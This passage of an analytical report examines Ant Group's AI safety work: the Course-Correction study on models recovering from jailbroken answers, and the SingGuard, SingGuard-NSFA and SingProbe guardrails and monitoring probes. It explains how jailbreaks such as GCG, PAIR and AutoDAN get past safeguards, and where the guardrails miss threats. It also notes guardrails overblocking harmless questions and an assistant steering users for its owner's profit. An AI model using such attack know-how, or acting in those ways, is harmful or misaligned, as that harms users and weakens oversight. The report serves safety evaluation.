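For the fourth problem, Zhong proposed two access rules. The first bases each access decision on the chain of people and programs behind the request and on their credentials. For instance, an employee who may not see salary records should not be able to get them through an assistant that has access. Under the second rule, neither people nor the model can bypass the critical security checks.

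To make fraud models trustworthy, Ant's researchers had mostly tried to give the models themselves the right properties. DKCF is instead based on the assumption that the model will make mistakes, and it adds a system to catch them. This approach seems sensible, but it depends on having a good procedure to check against. Security teams often have one, but a customer's question about whether to retire early is much harder to check that way. If another language model does the checking, it may also make the same error as the first.

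Ant has used DKCF in its own security operations. It says the system processes billions of log entries a day with minimal hallucination, which is when a model makes up false information, but it gives no hallucination rate. At that volume, even one error per million entries would mean thousands of errors a day.

### Course-Correction: changing the model

*Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) offers much better evidence because the researchers tested public models and reported the results in detail. Two of its nine authors, Haiqin Weng and Yan Liu, worked at Ant and also co-wrote the DKCF paper. The study examined whether a language model that has started a harmful answer can stop itself. Many attacks, called jailbreaks, work by getting a model to begin with something like "Sure, I am happy to help", after which it tends to continue.

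The researchers first measured the ability in ten models. They took 500 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and had each model continue from the first 10 tokens (words or word fragments) of that answer, then the first 20, and so on up to 80. At each length they generated 20 continuations of at most 32 tokens and used GPT-4o to count how many turned away from the harmful content. The score is the average share that did so.

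The scores varied widely. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 96%. A larger model is not necessarily better at stopping itself, since Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 85% with 7 billion parameters but only 18% with 72 billion.

To teach the skill, the researchers built a set of 750,000 preferences without asking people to rank any answers:

1. They took 50,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer.
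2. They cut each answer at about one, two, three and four fifths of its length.
3. After each cut they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and had Llama 2 complete the correction.
4. They also had Llama 2 answer the request safely from the start.
5. They ranked the six answers, with the safe one first, earlier corrections above later ones, and the fully harmful answer last.

Six answers make 15 pairs, so 50,000 sets of six make 750,000 pairs. Three people checked a sample of 200 corrections and judged 98% of them successful. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

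| Measure | Llama 2, before and after | Qwen2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average correction score | 61.6% → 83.5% | 85.5% → 86.9% |
| Successful GCG attacks | 71.0% → 38.6% | 66.7% → 46.0% |
| Successful PAIR attacks | 10% → 8% | 26% → 25% |
| Successful AutoDAN attacks | 54% → 52% | 98% → 97% |
| Successful CipherChat attacks | 75% → 50% | 50% → 25% |

Both models had about 7 billion parameters. GCG uses a search algorithm to choose a string of characters to add to the request. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, AutoDAN searches for readable prompts that get past the model's safeguards, and CipherChat writes the conversation in a cipher.

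The training clearly helped against GCG but did almost nothing against PAIR and AutoDAN, and AutoDAN attacks on Qwen2 still succeeded 97% of the time. The CipherChat results look good, but all four rates are multiples of 25%, which may mean that the researchers tried very few prompts. The gain in the correction score also somewhat overstates the improvement, since the test and training requests came from the same public dataset.

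It is less clear that learning to correct course caused the improvement. A third of the training pairs contrast a completely safe answer with a worse one, and those pairs teach ordinary refusal. The main comparison is with untrained models, so it can't separate the two effects. A model trained only on the refusal pairs would have been a better comparison.

The overall loss in general performance appears small, though Xu and colleagues' reported figure of less than 1% is slightly too favourable. Llama 2 lost 1.1 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and Qwen2 fell from 8.41 to 7.95 on a ten-point test of conversation, but other scores rose.

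The paper, which Xu and colleagues presented in the industry track of EMNLP 2024, is good evidence that synthetic preferences can reduce some attacks, but it does not show whether Ant's own language models, Ling and Ring, are safe. Their safety has to be judged by their own training and their performance in comparable tests.

### Trustworthiness and alignment

Alignment means that a model's aims match human values. It overlaps with trustworthiness, but a system can have one without the other. A health assistant may aim to do what is best for a patient and still invent a dose. Another may do well on most of Ant's list, giving accurate, consistent answers, protecting the patient's records and resisting attacks, yet steer the patient towards the treatment that earns the assistant's owner the most.

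In the July 2024 white paper, value alignment was one of five qualities. Li Zhenhua, the director of Ant's research institute, gave it a much larger role at the World AI Conference in July 2026, where he called the choice of values, and how to align AI with human values, the fundamental problem of AI governance, according to Caixin's *蚂蚁集团研究院院长李振华：让AI模型对齐人类价值伦理* (2026). He proposed turning value principles into general rules and then into rules for each use, and evaluating models on safety, professional quality and humane care.

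A value principle for a health assistant might be that the patient's welfare comes first. A general rule could forbid the model from presenting a guess as a diagnosis, and a rule for a particular use could require it to send anyone with sudden chest pain to emergency care. A tester can check the last rule fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether the model follows the principle in situations no rule covers.

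Most of the older properties reappear in Li's account of the risks. He listed hallucination and unexplained decisions as technical risks, and the exposure of health data as a legal one. Under medical ethics, he asked whether patients can understand the basis and risks of a model's advice, and whether doctors will lose skills by relying on it. He also warned that unbalanced training data could make a model less accurate for particular groups of people or for rare diseases, which is the same fairness problem as in credit scoring.

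The hard part is deciding whose values count. When an assistant recommends an investment, the customer may want low fees while the company wants sales. Appealing to "human values" doesn't settle that conflict, so the rules for each use would have to settle it. A rule on whether Ant's assistant may favour Ant's own products would reveal more about the assistant's alignment than a general commitment to human welfare.

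Alignment also matters for harms much larger than bad advice. The July 2024 white paper listed complex agents and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, as future problems for testing, and called for common standards. A policy on catastrophic risk is more specific. In it, a developer names dangerous capabilities, tests for them and commits in advance to measures such as withholding a model. A company can sell safety tests and endorse human values without making such a commitment, so Tianjian and Li's proposal don't show what Ant would do if Ling or Ring developed dangerous capabilities, or whether Ant has joined the Chinese industry's safety commitments.

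## Guardrails for language models and agents

A guardrail is a classifier that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks unsafe content. Ant's AI Security Lab presented three in 2026: SingGuard for text and images, SingGuard-NSFA for agents, and SingProbe, which monitors a language model as it generates text. They are easier to judge than Ant Tianjian because the lab published detailed test results and released code for all three.

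Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 100 unsafe and 100 harmless messages, and a guardrail flags 90 of the unsafe ones and 30 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, its recall is 90%, and its F1 is 0.82. The F1 depends heavily on the mix of messages. With 10,000 harmless messages and the same error rates, the guardrail would raise 3,000 false alarms and its F1 would fall to 0.06. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so most of the alarms there may be false even if the guardrail has a high F1 on a balanced test.

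### SingGuard

Most guardrails learn a fixed list of forbidden content. But a bank and a hospital need different rules, and changing the list usually means training the model again. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads the rules each time it makes a decision:

f(x, P) → (y, c, z)

Here x is the content, which can include a user's question, images and an assistant's reply. P is the policy, a list of rules in plain language. The model returns a label y (safe or unsafe), the rule c that the content broke and, optionally, its reasoning z. For example, a bank could add a rule against promising investment returns, which would make "This fund will earn you 8% a year, guaranteed" unsafe even though a general list of harms might not cover it.

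SingGuard has three modes:

- Fast mode gives only the label and the rule, and takes 0.43 seconds on average.
- Slow mode checks the rules one by one before answering, and takes 7.28 seconds.
- Hybrid mode starts with a label and goes on to reason only if the model isn't confident. It averages 0.67 seconds.

Hybrid mode measures confidence by comparing the probabilities of the two labels. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, its confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. It would stop there with a threshold of 0.7 but continue with one of 0.9.

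The training data paired the same content with different rules, so that the correct label changed. After this first round of training, a model that had written "unsafe" might use its reasoning only to justify that verdict. Bai and colleagues therefore added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers but did not adjust the first word. The model could now earn the reward by overturning its first verdict. Accuracy under changed rules rose from 0.7090 to 0.7415.

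On 35 datasets in six groups, SingGuard had the highest average F1 in every group:

| Test group | SingGuard, 8 billion parameters | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Text with images | 0.909 | 0.884 |
| Images alone | 0.910 | 0.857 |
| Questions | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| Answers | 0.877 | 0.860 |
| Questions in many languages | 0.887 | 0.871 |
| Answers in many languages | 0.899 | 0.892 |

SingGuard's lead is large only for images. In the first group, the rival model LLaVAShield scored higher on five of the eight datasets. SingGuard was also trained on the training portions of some of the public datasets, which probably raised its scores even though the test portions were not used in training.

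The more interesting test is whether SingGuard follows rules that change. Bai and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model from Alibaba, on four kinds of case:

| Correct label under the default rules → under the changed rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 0.524 | 0.758 |
| Safe → unsafe | 0.380 | 0.570 |
| Safe → safe | 0.944 | 0.916 |
| Unsafe → safe | 0.738 | 0.722 |
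| Average accuracy | 0.6465 | 0.7415 |

The whole gain comes from content the guardrail should flag. SingGuard is clearly better at enforcing a new prohibition, though it still misses 43% of the content that only the changed rules forbid. It is slightly worse at letting permitted content through. Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model, reached 0.7085 without SingGuard's special training.

### Whose standard is "safe"?

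A "safe" label from SingGuard means only that the content breaks none of the rules in force. The default rules, which apply unless the operator supplies others, classify politically sensitive content as unsafe, along with sexual exploitation, weapons and hacking. Politically sensitive content includes political rumours, advocacy of fundamental change to a political system, incitement to illegal protests, distorted accounts of sensitive historical events, and insults or malicious caricatures aimed at political leaders.

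Under these rules, an essay arguing that a monarchy should become a republic or a newspaper cartoon of a president could count as unsafe, though many countries protect both. The default probably reflects Chinese legal requirements for public AI services, but a developer elsewhere who downloads a "safety" model may not realise that it includes a judgment about political dissent. A score on a test built from the same categories partly measures agreement with that judgment.

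Operators can replace SingGuard's default rules, which is an advantage over a fixed list, but the model may not fully follow the new ones. It still gave the wrong answer in 28% of the cases that the changed rules made safe. Bai and colleagues don't break that figure down by topic, so it is unclear how often the model would keep flagging political content after an operator removed the political rules.

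A guardrail can also flag a question about forbidden conduct as if it were the conduct itself. In *COGNIT-Guard*, a paper from outside Ant, Hao Chen (2026) tested a different model on 238 harmless legal and compliance questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under Chinese law. The model flagged 85 of them before it was trained on such questions and one afterwards. Training can fix the problem, but developers first have to decide that wrongly blocking such questions matters and collect the examples.

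### SingGuard-NSFA

An agent can delete files or send money itself, whereas a chatbot's bad instructions do harm when someone follows them. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from model outputs to agent actions. NSFA stands for "not secure for agents". Ant open-sourced the guardrail in July, according to TechNode's *Ant Group unveils AI safety models for agents and multimodal systems* (2026).

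Li and colleagues sorted the threats by three standard aims of computer security: keeping information confidential, preventing unauthorised changes and keeping a service available. Their list has 185 variants in seven domains. Five domains concern requests to an agent:

- attempts to override its instructions
- malicious code
- theft of information
- dangerous use of tools
- waste of computing resources

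The other two concern the agent's responses, which may contain hazardous instructions or leak credentials.

The guardrail was trained on pairs of similarly worded texts, one risky and one harmless, written by 74 open language models. For instance, a harmless request to ignore an earlier question shares words with an attempt to override an agent's instructions. Such pairs train the guardrail not to rely on alarming words alone.

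The finished guardrail can write out its reasoning, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, or make a quick check in about 50 milliseconds. For the quick check, it reads the text once and passes a numerical summary of it to small classifiers, one for each domain. Developers can add another classifier without retraining the main model. In a speed test, going from five classifiers to 50,000 added 9 milliseconds.

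All four sizes of the guardrail scored at least 94% F1 on the lab's own tests. The largest version, with 9 billion parameters, scored 91.29% on 3,435 items adapted from five public datasets. Two-thirds of those items were unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored about 81%. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 4% of the harmless requests in the lab's own test and about 33% in the adapted one, or roughly 375 of 1,120. The harmless items in the adapted test came from datasets about attacks, so ordinary requests would probably cause fewer false alarms.

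Another experiment suggests that the lab's own tests favour models trained on its data. Li and colleagues added their small classifiers to Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta. Its F1 rose by 17.6 points on their test of requests but by only 3.0 points on the adapted one. Part of the difference may be that Llama Guard 3 already scored higher on the adapted test and had less room to improve.

The labels are also less independent than they look. Seven AI models voted on each test item, and four votes were enough to decide its label. Two of the seven had also checked the training data, and three belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, on which the guardrail is built. If these models make the same mistake, the guardrail can learn it and the test will count it as correct. Li and colleagues warn that their results may be inflated because they built the list of threats, the training data and two of the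 three tests themselves.

SingGuard-NSFA checks one piece of text at a time and isn't designed to catch harm that builds up over several steps. For example, if a customer lets an agent spend 500 yuan and it makes three purchases of 200 yuan each, every purchase looks acceptable separately, but together they exceed the limit. The guardrail also can't inspect images. Its categories match 8 of the 17 agent threats listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The missing threats include failures that spread between agents and weaknesses in the surrounding system, such as poor audit logs. Having a category for a threat also doesn't mean that the guardrail detects it reliably.

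### SingProbe

SingGuard and SingGuard-NSFA are separate models that have to process the text again. SingProbe, which followed in August, avoids this by using the language model's internal states, long lists of numbers that the model produces at each token to represent the text so far. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network, or probe, that takes these states from three of the model's layers. At every token, it scores the intent behind the user's question, the safety of the answer and the risk of hallucination. The probe for Ant's Ling-3.0-flash has about 5 million parameters, while the model itself has 124 billion.

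The main difficulty in training is that the labels usually apply to whole answers. An unsafe answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If training treats every token in it as unsafe, the probe learns to raise the alarm at harmless openings. Cui and colleagues therefore give more weight to tokens that the probe already considers risky:

weight of token t = e^(βpₜ/T) ÷ the sum of e^(βpᵢ/T) over all tokens i

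Here pₜ is the estimated risk at token t. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights differ, and β, which runs from 0 to 1, controls how far training relies on the probe's estimates. Take an answer of three tokens, with an illustrative temperature of 0.25:

| Estimated risk | Weight when β = 1 | Weight when β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

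Training at β = 1 concentrates mostly on the third token. If the answer is unsafe, this does little to make the probe classify the first two tokens as unsafe. If the answer is safe, the third token is a false alarm, and training concentrates on correcting it. Early in training, a high estimate may be an accident, so the method keeps β low while the estimates are close together and raises it as they spread out.

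Anthropic and Alibaba had already built probes of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers++ and Kelp. Cui and colleagues reproduced both training methods using the same model and data. On eight sets of answers, SingProbe had an average F1 of 0.873, compared with 0.865 for Anthropic's method, 0.863 for Alibaba's and 0.854 for equal weights. It located the unsafe part of an answer about as well as Anthropic's method did. The weighting helps, but the lab's larger contribution was to train probes for 29 open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and connect them to two widely used programs for running models.

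The probe also adds very little delay. With Ling-3.0-flash, it increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5%. If it also checks the user's prompt, the wait for the first token grows by about 1% to 2%. SingGuard's 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.877 on the same eight sets, only slightly higher than the probe.

An operator may be able to act before anything harmful appears. Cui and colleagues took 500 safe openings and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe where the probe's score was lowest, compared with 43% where it was highest. Another AI model judged the continuations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the trend is strong.

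The hallucination score is less reliable. It averaged 0.73 on answers that Ling-3.0-flash wrote itself, compared with 0.65 for the best rival method. On one set of difficult reasoning problems it scored 0.49, no better than guessing (0.5).

A medical version, SingProbe-Med, also tries to correct the answer. When the probe detects risk, the system lowers the scores of words favoured by a second version of the medical model that was trained to make medical errors. According to the technical report, this changed 12.58% of the originally wrong answers to safe and another 12.45% to uncertain. It also made 1.84% of the originally safe answers worse or uncertain. 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026), an article on the public release in September, overstates the benefit by describing the combined 25.03% as corrected.

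A probe works only with the model it was trained for. As Hao Chen points out, it can't screen a request before that model starts processing it, or protect a closed model whose internal states are hidden. Chen discusses SingProbe and SingGuard, but Chen's main experiments test other models, so they neither confirm nor contradict Ant's results. Outsiders can test the probes themselves, since the lab has released them along with a benchmark.

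SingProbe also uses SingGuard's categories, including politically sensitive content. An operator can ignore the political score for a user's question. But SingProbe gives the answer a single safety score, trained on data the lab labelled under the same categories. Removing their influence from that score would probably require retraining, whereas a SingGuard operator can at least rewrite the rules.

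### APASS and "know your agent"

None of these guardrails can establish whether an agent has permission to spend someone's money. On September 11, 2026, Ant launched APASS, a system for checking agents that take part in commerce, 财经网 reported in *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026). APASS has to establish who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and whether its behaviour is trustworthy. It registers the agent's identity, keeps verifying it, checks the agent's conduct against the user's intent and stores evidence of what happened.

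Ant calls the underlying idea "know your agent", which echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks make. Chen Liang, chief technology officer of Ant's security division, said its core parts are a reliable link between the agent and its user, and continuing checks on the user's intent and the limits of the authorisation. Chen Liang believes most of the security methods Ant developed for Alipay still apply. The difference is that users may be absent when an agent pays, and may have given it broader authority than an ordinary automatic payment requires.

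Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket for no more than 600 yuan, and it buys one for 550 yuan but for the wrong day. The agent has a valid identity and kept to the spending limit, and a content guardrail would not flag its request as unsafe, so none of these checks would catch the mistake. A better model might have avoided it, but even an excellent model needs permission to pay. When it gets something wrong, the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment company has to bear the cost.

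Trust in an agent therefore depends partly on authorisation and liability. APASS can help with authorisation where the limits are precise, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted shops. Checking intent is much harder when the instruction is to "buy my mother something nice". For liability, stored records can show what the user approved and what the agent did. These records begin to fill the gap in accountability left by Ant's four properties, but they don't settle who pays. Chen Liang acknowledged that no single company can build the whole system. Ant also has a conflict of interest if it processes the payment, checks the agent and holds the evidence in a dispute about its own conduct.

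At the launch, Ant said that more than 1 million agents from 442 providers had connected to APASS, and that 110,000 of them (about 11%) were active. These figures show interest from developers, but they don't include the number of payments, the rate of unauthorised purchases or how often users got their money back. Chen Liang said commerce by agents was still at an early stage.
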